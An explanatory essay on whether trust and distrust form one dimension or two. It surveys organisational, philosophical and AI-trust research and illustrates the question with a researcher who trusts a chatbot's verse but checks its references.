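# Trust and distrust as one dimension or two

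## What are trust, distrust and reliance?

Trust and distrust are attitudes that people take towards other people, organisations and machines when something of value depends on how those others behave. Scholars of psychology, sociology and management have long disagreed about how the two relate. Many treat them as opposite ends of one scale, while others treat them as separate things, each with its own scale. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted questionnaires from those fields but have only recently begun to discuss the disagreement behind them.

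A medical researcher might use a chatbot for two jobs. She has it write comic verse for her colleagues' farewell parties and reads the result aloud from the screen, often without looking at it first. She also asks it for references for her articles, but checks every title, author and journal before adding anything to the manuscript. If a questionnaire asked her to rate her trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7, it would be unclear which number she should give, because a 6 would describe her trust in its verse well enough, but her trust in its references would be closer to a 2.

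Her caution about references has some basis. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 language models, the systems behind chatbots, to supply it. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the model gave a title that matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models and was 35.3% for the five released in 2026. Even when a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was wrong about half the time, usually because the model kept the true first author and invented the others. The models worked without web search, so a chatbot that looks papers up may do better.

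### Trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", the definition workplace researchers cite most. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting party, and it holds whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other.

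Mayer and colleagues defined trust with people in mind, and their definition applies to another party that seems to act with a will of its own. They say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, offer a definition that fits machines more easily, which they developed for systems such as autopilots and process controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or an automated system. According to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, this is now the most common definition in research on trust in AI.

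The two definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude, whereas the willingness in Mayer and colleagues' definition would be an intention in this chain. Later writers on AI often combine the two. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023), for instance, describes trust both as an attitude and as a person's willingness to rely on AI where there is risk and uncertainty. For both literatures, trust can be defined as the willingness to rely on someone or something under risk, based on the expectation that they or it will serve one's goals.

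All these definitions include risk. The researcher reads the chatbot's poem unrevised to a room full of colleagues, so she has something to lose, though not much. If she instead asked for ten poems at her desk and threw away the bad ones, a bad poem would do her no harm, and the question of trust would hardly arise. Trust also requires more than being able to predict what the chatbot will do. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. He is predictable, and this makes his staff less willing to risk telling him anything.

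Trust can also be specific to some of the things a person or machine does. Someone may be excellent at technical analysis but bad with customers, so Mayer and colleagues conclude that anyone who asks about trust must also ask "trust them to do what?" Lee and See apply the same idea to machines. They use "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes instead of the system as a whole. The researcher's attitude is highly specific in this sense. Someone who had heard only that chatbots are "good" or "bad", and treated verse and references alike, would have a much less specific attitude.

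### Distrust

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, define distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct", and trust as confident positive ones. Because the expectations must be confident, a person who has never used a chatbot and has no idea what to expect of its references does not distrust them in this sense, although she has little trust in them either. The medical researcher, who confidently expects some of the references to be false, does distrust them.

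An expectation of this kind tends to show in people's behaviour. A later review, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), lists monitoring, checking, withholding information and limiting one's dependence on the other party as behaviours that go with distrust. These are fallible signs of distrust, since a person whose employer requires two signatures may check the work of a colleague she trusts completely.

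One source of confusion is that Lee and See use the word "distrust" differently. They use it for trust that falls short of what the system can do, and "overtrust" for trust that exceeds it. Distrust in this sense is always a mistake. Under the definition of Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, a person's distrust may or may not be a mistake.

### Trustworthiness and reliance

Trust and distrust belong to the person who holds them, whereas trustworthiness consists of the properties of another person or a system that justify trusting it. Mayer and colleagues name three such properties: ability in the relevant field, benevolence towards the trusting party, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Since an autopilot has no goodwill, Lee and See translate these into a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether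 its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether it is now used for that purpose). People can judge these properties only by what they perceive, so Scharowski and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's assessment, from the system's actual trustworthiness.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on another's word or on a system's output. It often accompanies trust, and Lee and See cite many studies in which operators used the automation they trusted and rejected the rest. But trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the other two. Suppose three hospitals each have a program that recommends drug doses. In the first, the program is full of errors. The doctor trusts it, but the network is down, so she works out the doses by hand. This is trust without trustworthiness or reliance. In the second, the program is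 excellent, but the doctor is suspicious of it and ignores it, so there is trustworthiness without trust or reliance. In the third, the program is full of errors and the doctor knows it, but the rules oblige him to prescribe whatever it recommends, so there is reliance without trust or trustworthiness.

Real cases resemble each of these. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it. They also mention paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Mayer and colleagues observe that strict controls, or the lack of any alternative, can make people cooperate with someone they do not trust.

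An observer therefore cannot infer a person's trust from her behaviour alone. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their level of trust with the level of risk they see in the situation, and take the risk only if the trust is greater. The medical researcher's behaviour then has two possible explanations. She might have the same moderate trust in the chatbot throughout, which is enough for a farewell poem but too little for an article with her name on it. Or she might expect good verse and bad references. An observer would have to ask her what she expects to know which explanation is right. In the case as described, she expects false references, so distrust is part of the explanation, though the higher stakes no doubt add to her care.

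Overreliance is acting on wrong advice, and underreliance is failing to act on correct advice. The older literature on automation calls these misuse and disuse. Lee and See's examples of overreliance include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The paper mills are their example of underreliance.

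Overreliance on chatbots can lead to false references in published papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, 295 of which contained references that a language model appeared to have invented. The share rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In an earlier audit of biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues found an article on surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Such audits cannot establish how each false reference got into a paper, but an author who copied one from a chatbot without looking it up relied on wrong advice.

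Both errors concern particular pieces of advice, so they are a poor guide to whether someone's general attitude is reasonable. A doctor who always follows a program that is right 99 times in 100 will overrely on it the one time it is wrong, but may still have been sensible to trust it. The medical researcher distrusts the chatbot's references and so spends time looking them up, but she doesn't underrely on them as long as she uses the ones that prove to be genuine.

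### Warranted and unwarranted attitudes

Whether trust or distrust is reasonable depends on how it relates to trustworthiness. On this question, AI researchers most often draw on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which ties both attitudes to a "contract", a specific behaviour that a person expects of a system, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she perceives it as capable of doing so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She distrusts it if she perceives it as incapable of keeping the contract and for that reason does not accept the vulnerability.

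On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and distrust is warranted if the system's lack of trustworthiness causes it. Otherwise the attitude is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has an attractive interface. If a user trusts its predictions because of the interface, making the predictions worse would not change her trust, so her trust is unwarranted even if the predictions happen to be good. If she trusts it because the predictions have been good, her trust should fall as they get worse. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change how well the system actually performs, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

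The same test works for distrust. Suppose someone connected the researcher's chatbot to a database of real papers, so that its references became correct. If her distrust faded as she found fewer errors, the chatbot's unreliability had caused it. If she distrusted the references only because she disliked the company that sells the chatbot, correcting them would not reduce her distrust, and Jacovi and colleagues would call it unwarranted even though the references had been bad.

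Scharowski and colleagues use a simpler definition that leaves out causes, in which trust is warranted when the AI is trustworthy and distrust is warranted when it is untrustworthy. This is easier to apply, because an experimenter usually knows how good the system is but seldom knows what caused each participant's attitude. Warranted distrust can then mean distrust of a system that is untrustworthy in the respect concerned. If the chatbot often invented references, that alone would not warrant distrust of its verse. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want users to have warranted distrust wherever a system cannot do what people might expect of it, because users who know about a flaw can still make good use of the system.

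Much of the research on these attitudes belongs to explainable AI, a field that develops methods for showing people how an AI system arrived at an output. For example, a method might mark the entries in a loan application that counted most towards a refusal. Many studies in the field assume that explaining a system's outputs increases users' trust in it. Peters and Visser, following Kästner and colleagues, call this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis.

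### One dimension or two

In the one-dimensional view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single continuum, so less of one always means more of the other. In the two-dimensional view, they are separate dimensions, each running from low to high. They may be correlated, but in this view both can also be high, or both low, towards the same person or thing.

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies are the best-known advocates of two dimensions in management research. In their 2006 review, Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie place Mayer and colleagues on the one-dimensional side, together with most earlier work on trust, but they admit that many of the scholars they sorted never stated a view, so the reviewers often had to infer one. Practice in AI research is just as unsettled. Some users of the TPA scale, the most common trust questionnaire in the field, compute one score from it and others compute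 two. The choice determines how the medical researcher can answer. On a one-dimensional questionnaire she would mark a single point between distrust and trust, while on a two-dimensional one she would rate how much she trusts the chatbot and, separately, how much she distrusts it.

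## Is distrust only the absence of trust?

On a one-dimensional questionnaire, less trust always means more distrust. Many philosophers object that a person may have neither attitude. A train passenger, for example, may have no idea whether the stranger opposite keeps his promises. She doesn't trust him to keep them, but she doesn't distrust him either.

Philosophers call trust and distrust contraries, not contradictories, because it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. Two descriptions are contradictories if exactly one of them must apply, as with "married" and "unmarried" for any adult. They are contraries if they cannot both apply but neither has to. A bath cannot be hot and cold at once, but it can be lukewarm. D'Cruz (2020), in the handbook chapter *Trust and Distrust*, describes this view as widely endorsed and cites Trudy Govier, Karen Jones, Russell Hardin and Edna Ullmann-Margalit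 for it.

### Having neither attitude

In the simplest cases of neither trust nor distrust, someone lacks evidence. D'Cruz says that he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues in financial planning. Following Hardin, he contrasts this "wait and see" attitude with the insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear that usually comes with distrust. Trust can also disappear without distrust replacing it. He imagines learning that a person with a long record of reliability never had a feasible alternative. Her record no longer supports trust in her, but she has done nothing to deserve distrust.

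Distrust also has consequences that a mere lack of trust does not. Someone who learns that she wrongly distrusted a friend has reason to apologise to him, while someone who had no opinion of him does not. Distrust changes how people interpret new evidence, too. Govier observes that a distrustful person tends to be suspicious of even good behaviour and to see it as misleading. The passenger on the train, by contrast, could take the stranger's good behaviour at face value.

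In other cases people have plenty of evidence, but neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. D'Cruz describes someone who enjoys bringing snacks to faculty meetings but doesn't want her colleagues to count on her for them. She might resent it if they trusted her to do it, and she certainly wouldn't want them to distrust her about it. Her colleagues can avoid both by treating the snacks as a kindness.

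Ullmann-Margalit (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, considers people who neither trust nor distrust someone. When they lack sufficient reason for either, she thinks they need a presumption, a starting assumption that later evidence can overturn. A bank that asks every caller for a password acts on a presumption of distrust, although its staff may have no opinion of any particular caller. She doubts that distrust is the safer presumption, though some writers seem to take this for granted.

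The contraries view also holds that trust and distrust exclude each other. Philosophers have argued less for this than for the possibility of neither trusting nor distrusting. D'Cruz, again following Ullmann-Margalit, limits the claim of exclusion to a single domain or matter. On this view, the medical researcher can trust her chatbot's poetry and distrust its references, but she cannot both trust and distrust its references. Advocates of two dimensions often reject even this limited claim.

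### Hawley's commitment account

Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) contains one of the few philosophical theories of distrust, and it explains why people sometimes neither trust nor distrust someone. Her argument begins with an example of a person relying on someone without trusting her. A woman regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities, and a colleague relies on eating her leftovers. If she eats it all one day, he may be disappointed, but she hasn't betrayed him and owes him no apology.

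Not relying on someone does not always mean distrusting them, just as relying on someone does not always mean trusting them. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, and perhaps offensive, to say that she distrusts them in this respect. If they surprised her with a bottle, she would have no reason to feel remorse for not relying on them.

Hawley thinks both cases lack a commitment, since nobody undertook to provide lunch or champagne. If someone had, a sense of betrayal or remorse could be appropriate. She concludes that trust and distrust are appropriate only where the other person has a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts her view with that of philosophers who think trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill.

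For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. Hawley counts commitments very broadly. They may be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and some come with a person's role.

Neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment. Hawley imagines two armed people who meet by chance in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. One may be able to predict whether the other will shoot. But nobody in the desert has promised, even implicitly, to respect life, so it is not appropriate for either person to trust or distrust the other to let him live.

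Under Hawley's definitions, a person who believes that a commitment exists must either trust or distrust, because she either relies on the commitment or doesn't. Suppose a new plumber has promised to come on Friday. His customer has no idea whether he will, and nothing she plans to do depends on it. By Hawley's definition she distrusts him, which seems wrong.

In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) offers similar counterexamples. Hilary knows that an online shop will keep its promise to deliver before Christmas, but she buys the present locally to support local companies. Ethel turns down a reliable friend's offer to water her plants because another friend, who has been having personal problems, would benefit from something to do. Neither woman relies on the promise, but both trust whoever made it. Tallant therefore adds that non-reliance is distrust only when it is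 due to reservations about whether the other party can be relied on. He also allows for trust without reliance, provided the person believes she could rely on the other party if necessary. Under these amended definitions, the plumber's customer neither trusts nor distrusts him.

D'Cruz raises a different problem, that people may fail for reasons other than a lack of commitment. In one example, a newly qualified lawyer begs to represent his uncle in a difficult case. The uncle does not doubt his nephew's commitment but declines because the nephew is too inexperienced. Whether this is distrust seems to depend on further details, such as whether the uncle thinks his nephew ought to know his own limits better. D'Cruz also describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out if certain borrowers default. The financier believes they are committed to repaying, but he does not rely on them to do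 so and hopes they fail. Some people would hesitate to call this distrust, and D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to someone as a threat. Tallant's amendment does not help here, because the financier has reservations about whether the borrowers will pay.

How many people neither trust nor distrust someone also depends on how sure a person must be to count as distrusting them. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies require confident negative expectations. Meena Krishnamurthy, who writes about Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates, similarly requires a confident belief that others will not act justly. Hawley and D'Cruz think distrust needs no confident prediction of misbehaviour. A patient who suspects that a doctor is inattentive may distrust the doctor without expecting any particular lapse. If suspicion is enough, fewer people have neither attitude, but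 people with no view at all still neither trust nor distrust.

Hawley's theory fits machines badly. In her view, people rely on a bookshelf but do not trust it, because it has no commitment to hold their books. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reports that some philosophers consider trust in artefacts a category mistake. If they are right, the medical researcher can strictly speaking distrust only the people behind the chatbot. But the gap between trust and distrust does not depend on commitments. Under Lee and See's definition, which covers machines, someone new to chatbots can still neither trust nor distrust them.

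### Is lost trust always distrust?

Faulkner (2015) argues in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* that trust and distrust look like mere contraries only because philosophers concentrate on three-place trust, in which X trusts Y to do Z, as when a driver trusts a mechanic to give her a fair quote. Faulkner thinks that two-place trust, in which X simply trusts Y, is more basic, and that one-place trust, the attitude of a generally trusting person, is more basic still.

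He accepts that three-place trust and distrust are contraries. In his view, three-place trust combines an attitude with an act of reliance, so it can be absent simply because there is no act of reliance. He does not trust his mechanic to deliver his mail, but only because that is not the mechanic's job.

Faulkner argues that two-place trust is different because it consists of favourable presumptions about another person's goodwill. Someone who trusts her parents leaves her diary on the desk and presumes that they won't read it. Someone who trusts her partner presumes that he is faithful, and would not be reassured if he promised to be. Faulkner says that losing these presumptions leaves her with distrust, and concludes that trust and distrust can be contradictory. He also points out that nobody says "X distrusts Y to do Z", which he takes as a sign that distrust belongs with the two-place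 form.

D'Cruz replies that in all these cases someone starts out trusting and then loses that trust. At most, the cases show that people who lose trust end up distrusting, not that everyone who lacks trust distrusts. A woman meeting her brother's new wife for the first time may have no presumptions about her to lose. Even people who lose trust sometimes become agnostic instead of distrustful, as the case of the person who had no alternative but to be reliable suggests.

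Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, rejects the assumption that three-place trust, or trusting someone to do something, includes an act. He imagines that he is planning a party when his friend Tom offers to buy the drinks. He accepts only because Tom is fragile and needs to feel needed. He is not reliant on Tom, but he trusts him to buy the drinks and will be disappointed in him if he doesn't. Noonan holds that this trust consists of believing that Tom is committed to buying the drinks and that he can be relied on to do so because he recognises the commitment. On this account, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but doubt that they can be relied on to meet it.

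This lets Noonan explain Faulkner's examples without making two-place trust basic. A driver believes that her mechanic is committed to giving her an honest quote. If she stops believing that he will give her one, but still believes he is committed to it, she distrusts him. She does not distrust him to deliver her mail, because she doesn't think he is committed to delivering it. She might distrust a postman to deliver it if she thought he was scared of her dog.

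But Noonan agrees too quickly with Faulkner that the driver must end up distrusting the mechanic, since ceasing to believe something is not the same as doubting it. Perhaps she believed he was honest only because a friend had recommended him, and she now learns that the friend meant a different garage. She no longer has a reason to trust him, but she hasn't learned anything that would make her distrust him. She may get a second quote, but someone new in town might do that too, without distrusting the mechanic. Faulkner's examples are persuasive partly because people seldom stop trusting a parent or partner unless they have learned something bad about them.

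D'Cruz has some sympathy with Faulkner's point about language but suggests that people can distrust someone in a particular domain. A homeowner might distrust a neighbour with her wiring but not with her plumbing. But D'Cruz thinks such distrust is harder to confine to one domain than trust is. If the neighbour offers to do wiring that is beyond him, he may not know the limits of his competence, which gives her reason to be wary of his plumbing too. If he offers because he doesn't much care what happens to her, she has reason to distrust him even more widely.

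### Three models

In a chapter of the German psychology textbook *Psychologie von Risiko und Vertrauen* (2023), Basel and Brühl distinguish three models of how trust and distrust relate. Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024) describe much the same three models in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings* and credit them to Guo and colleagues.

To compare the models, let *t* be the amount of trust and *d* the amount of distrust a person has towards something, each from 0 to 1.

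In the model of strict opposites, high trust is the same as low distrust, so *d* = 1 − *t*. A person with 0.3 trust must have 0.7 distrust, and a person with no trust must have complete distrust.

In the model of opposites with a neutral zone, each person has a single score *s* from −1 to 1. Positive scores mean trust, negative scores mean distrust, and zero means neither. Trust *t* is the larger of *s* and 0, and distrust *d* is the larger of −*s* and 0, so at least one of them is always zero, and both are zero when *s* is. The neutral zone could also be a band of scores around zero. *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (2026), for instance, labels a middle range of this kind "untrust".

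In the two-dimensional model, *t* and *d* can take any pair of values, including two high ones.

Trust can be plotted on the horizontal axis of a graph and distrust on the vertical axis. If the two are strict opposites, a person can fall only on a diagonal line. In the neutral-zone model, a person can fall only on the axes, and in the two-dimensional model, anywhere in the square. The neutral-zone model is still one-dimensional, because the two axes form a single line bent at a right angle at zero, and one number is enough to give a person's position on it.

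Accounts differ on who belongs in the neutral zone. Verhoest and colleagues mention people who are indifferent to each other or don't know that the other exists. In Paaßen and colleagues' summary of Basel and Brühl, the zone contains people who are suspicious and looking for information about someone's intentions. Paaßen and colleagues also say the model is a response to findings that trust and distrust can coexist. But if people in the neutral zone have neither attitude, the model has no place for anyone who has both.

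The contraries view matches the neutral-zone model exactly. On the contraries view, no one can trust and distrust the same thing in the same respect, and only the two-dimensional model allows that combination. The passenger on the train, who has no trust and no distrust, is a counterexample to the view that the two are strict opposites. But she isn't evidence for two dimensions, because a single scale can place her at zero. The people in the desert aren't evidence for two dimensions either, because a scale can fail to apply to a case, which is why questionnaires sometimes offer "not applicable" as an answer.

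Distrust can be more than a lack of trust without being a separate dimension. An overdrawn bank account, for example, is more than empty, but it cannot also be in credit. In its account of the two-dimensional view, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) nevertheless starts from the idea that distrust involves more than a lack of trust, and infers that someone with high trust need not have low distrust. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Lewicki, McAllister and Bies illustrate the separation of trust and distrust by contrasting low trust with high distrust. A single scale with a neutral middle can also represent that contrast, with low trust near 0 and high distrust near −1.

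### What two dimensions would require

The two-dimensional conception also requires that a person's level of trust does not determine her level of distrust, even when her trust is high. Among people who trust a system equally strongly, some would have to distrust it a good deal and others hardly at all. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) frames the dispute as a question of whether trust and distrust can exist "simultaneously and independently". The two could still be correlated, but if they were almost perfectly opposed in practice, researchers would learn little more from measuring both than from measuring one.

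The trust and distrust must also concern the same thing in the same respect. The medical researcher might score 0.8 for trust in the chatbot's verse and −0.7 for trust in its references, but these are two scores on the same kind of scale. Her case shows that a single overall score is too crude, but someone who believes in one dimension can accept this and score each task separately. To refute this view, an advocate of two dimensions would have to find people who both trust and distrust the references, or show that some attitudes towards a person or system as a whole cannot be divided by task.

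Writers disagree about how well the evidence supports treating trust and distrust as two dimensions. According to the publisher's summary of Basel and Brühl's chapter in *Psychologie von Risiko und Vertrauen*, current empirical studies fit the two-dimensional model best. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites a 2016 work by Vaske, who complained that most writing in favour of two dimensions repeated common-sense assumptions instead of providing evidence.

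## Can someone trust and distrust the same thing at once?

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies think people can trust and distrust the same person at once, just as they can love and hate the same person. If so, a single scale from distrust to trust is not enough, because no point on it represents high levels of both. Their argument builds partly on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust and distrust as two ways of coping with an uncertain future.

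### Luhmann on uncertainty

Suppose a family goes abroad for a month and leaves a house sitter in charge. She might hold parties, forget to feed the cat, read their letters or leave the gas on. If they tried to think through every possibility, they would never leave. Luhmann called trust and distrust functional equivalents because he thought both make such situations simple enough for people to act, though in different ways. If the family trust the sitter, they set the bad outcomes aside and go. If they distrust her, they treat some bad outcomes as likely and prepare for those, perhaps by locking the study and asking a neighbour to look in.

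Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, suggest that trust and distrust lead to different mistakes. People who trust are more likely to miss a breach of trust, while people who distrust are more likely to see one that hasn't happened. They also note that distrust does not make life simpler by itself, because it requires further strategies, just as the family still have to find a willing neighbour.

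Luhmann wrote that trust and distrust "can be increased side by side", which Guo and colleagues take to mean that they are two separate judgements. But serving the same function does not imply that they can occur together, since stairs and a lift also serve the same function and nobody uses both at once. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, infer that if trust and distrust are opposites that serve the same function, they are unlikely to occur in the same relationship.

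On Luhmann's account, trust and distrust can occur together only if they concern different outcomes. The family can ignore the possibility that the sitter will steal from them while preparing for the possibility that she will forget the cat, but they cannot both ignore the possibility of parties and prepare for it.

Luhmann also argued that impersonal precautions can increase trust. If a company audits everyone's expenses, its managers have more reason to trust the staff who pass. But the distrust here is built into the company's rules, and a manager can trust her staff without distrusting any of them.

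### The argument from complex relationships

In *Trust dynamics and repair* (2017), an interview with Nicole Gillespie, Roy Lewicki recalls that one reviewer of the 1998 article thought its basic premise was wrong and the model a house of cards. He adds that nobody then had data to settle the matter. The article therefore made a theoretical case, in four steps.

It begins with the observation that most relationships have many facets. Two people who share an office may also write reports together, compete for promotion and cover for each other when a child is ill. Much of the earlier research had used laboratory games in which strangers decided whether to cooperate, and these left little room for such variety.

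People then gather experience in each facet. They acquire more reasons for both trust and distrust as they deal with each other more often, over a longer time and on more kinds of problem. For example, someone may trust a colleague to write excellent reports and still distrust him because he once took credit for someone else's work.

Expectations of benefit and expectations of harm have different sources and come with different feelings. Trust concerns what people hope for, and distrust concerns what they fear. Someone with little trust lacks hope and confidence and tends to hesitate, while someone with a lot of distrust is fearful, sceptical or cynical, and stays watchful. An employee may expect no favours from a new manager without fearing that he will harm her. She may also expect an established manager both to promote her and to blame her for his mistakes.

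Lewicki, McAllister and Bies conclude that trust and distrust can vary separately, so both can be high at the same time. They suggest that this may even be the most common condition in complex working relationships, and that scholars have overestimated how often people have high trust and low distrust.

The argument is weakest where it moves from separate reasons to separate attitudes. An employee might have many reasons to trust her manager and many reasons to distrust him, but still have one overall attitude. Similarly, a household's income and spending have different sources and can both be high, but the household has only one bank balance. To support this step, the article cites psychological research on ambivalence, which suggests that people can have positive and negative feelings towards the same thing without merging them. This research makes it plausible that trust and distrust can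 coexist, but doesn't show that they do.

### The four combinations

If trust and distrust can each be low or high, there are four combinations. According to Saunders and colleagues, "low" in this framework means that the attitude is absent, not slight. Scharowski and colleagues apply the framework to people who use chatbots.

People with low trust and low distrust have no firm reason to expect good or bad treatment. They keep their dealings with the other party casual and distant, and usually develop trust, distrust, or both as they learn more. An example is someone who tries a chatbot for the first time and knows nothing about what language models can do.

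High trust with low distrust usually follows a run of good experiences. People then pursue shared goals with the other party and extend the relationship to new matters. They also tend to disregard evidence against the other party. A user who has seen only the chatbot's excellent poems might also ask it for scientific references and rely on them.

People with low trust and high distrust avoid depending on the other party. If they have no choice, they limit their dealings, put controls in place and monitor the other party closely. A user who has been given several false references might stop using the chatbot or double-check everything it produces. This would protect her from more false references, but she might miss out on its good verse.

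People who have both high trust and high distrust build on the parts of the relationship that have gone well and limit the others. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie cite a field study of Italian journalists, who built trust with politicians to get information but verified it before publication. The medical researcher, who reads out the chatbot's verse but checks its references, also has this combination. Scharowski and colleagues consider it the best of the four combinations for a chatbot user, because her trust and distrust both match what the system can do.

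Some cases are hard to classify. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie give the example of a farmer with high trust and low distrust, who leaves vegetables on an unattended stand and relies on customers to pay. He also locks the cash box and bolts it to the stand, which they call "appropriate measures of distrust". He seems to trust people to pay for vegetables but not to leave a box of money alone. If so, his trust and distrust concern different acts, and perhaps different people.

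### The domain objection

Critics of the framework say the same about most of its examples. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis (2007), who also wrote the 1995 model of organisational trust, replied that trust is specific to a domain, meaning a particular kind of task or matter. Their example, as Saunders and colleagues report it, is a colleague whom others trust to produce excellent research but would not want to present it to senior executives. They saw this as trust in the colleague's research and distrust of his presentations, rather than a mixture of both towards one thing, and each judgement fits on a one-dimensional scale. They thought that feeling both trust and distrust towards someone in general was unlikely and could not last.

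Lewicki's own examples fit this objection well. The 2006 review describes a person who trusts their spouse to look after the children but not to drive the sports car, because the spouse has little experience with manual gears. In the 2017 interview, Lewicki says he trusts his wife with their children but not to clean his office, where she might throw out a research paper in progress. The review also gives a general form, in which A trusts B to do X and Y but distrusts B to do Z. It concludes that the proper answer to whether one trusts someone is "to do what?", almost exactly the question Mayer and colleagues recommended in 1995.

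The two sides may therefore disagree less about the facts than about how to summarise them. Suppose a person has a score from −1 to 1 for each of *n* domains, as in the neutral-zone model. Her overall trust *T* could be the sum of her positive scores divided by *n*, and her overall distrust *D* the sum of the sizes of her negative scores divided by *n*. The medical researcher's scores are 0.8 for verse and −0.7 for references, so her *T* is 0.4 and her *D* is 0.35. She has a good deal of both trust and distrust towards the chatbot as a whole, although she has only one score for each task.

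Advocates of two dimensions can reply that people also judge others as a whole. Guo and colleagues think that a long relationship probably contains both domain-specific judgements and overall ones. Some decisions, such as whether to marry someone, require an overall judgement. They also cite a 1993 theory by Sitkin and Roth, in which trust concerns whether someone performs particular tasks reliably, while distrust arises from a more general clash of values. If distrust is general in this way, it can't be tied to particular tasks within a relationship. A manager might trust a salesman to meet every target and still distrust him because their values clash.

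But the manager's attitudes concern different things about the salesman, his skill and his values. Guo and colleagues, including Lewicki, offer three reasons why trust and distrust may coexist in one relationship. People may trust another party's integrity but not its competence. The accountants in a firm may trust a partner whom the sales team distrusts. Distrust at the start of an alliance may also give way to trust later. None of these cases requires one person to trust and distrust the same thing in the same respect at the same time.

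The domain objection has a weakness too, because people can divide domains as finely as they like. If a patient both trusts and distrusts her surgeon, a critic can say that she trusts his operating and distrusts his aftercare. If she both trusts and distrusts his operating, the critic can divide it into planning and stitching. A critic who always answers this way makes the one-dimensional view impossible to refute. A fair test needs a case in which the task and the moment stay fixed.

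### Seeking a second opinion

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient with a bacterial infection and prescribes antibiotics. That evening the patient takes the first tablet and books an appointment with another doctor. Taking the tablet looks like trust and booking the appointment looks like distrust, but both concern whether the diagnosis is right.

A single estimate can explain her behaviour, so the behaviour does not show that she has both attitudes. Suppose she thinks the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right. Leaving a real infection untreated would do her 20 units of harm, and taking antibiotics needlessly would do her 1. The expected harm from taking them is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the expected harm from not taking them is 0.8 × 20 = 16, so she should take them. Suppose also that the time and money needed for a second opinion are a burden of 0.5 units, but that it would spare her 5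 units of harm if the first doctor is wrong. Its expected benefit is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is more than 0.5, so she should also seek a second opinion.

Even a patient who gave the diagnosis only a 20% chance of being right would be better off taking the tablets, since her expected loss would be 0.8 with them and 4 without. So someone who mostly believes the doctor and someone who mostly doesn't can do the same two things.

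If the patient is consistent, her expectations also cannot make her both trust and distrust the diagnosis. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies define both attitudes as requiring confidence. The probabilities that the diagnosis is right and that it is wrong add up to 1, so she cannot be confident of both. Their definitions therefore make trust and distrust exclude each other on a single yes-or-no question.

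A patient can have plenty of evidence both for and against trusting a doctor. If one patient knows of 8 similar cases in which the doctor was right and 8 in which he was wrong, and another patient has never heard of him, each might put his chance of being right at 50%. A simple rule from Laplace estimates this chance as (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *w* + 2), where *r* is the number of times he was right and *w* the number of times he was wrong. By this rule, if both patients then learn of a new correct diagnosis, the first patient's estimate rises only to about 53%, while the second's rises to about 67%.

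This is a good reason to record two numbers, *r* and *w*, which can both be high. But they are counts of the reasons for trust and distrust, and each patient still has only one expectation. The experienced patient has more evidence than the newcomer but does not have more distrust.

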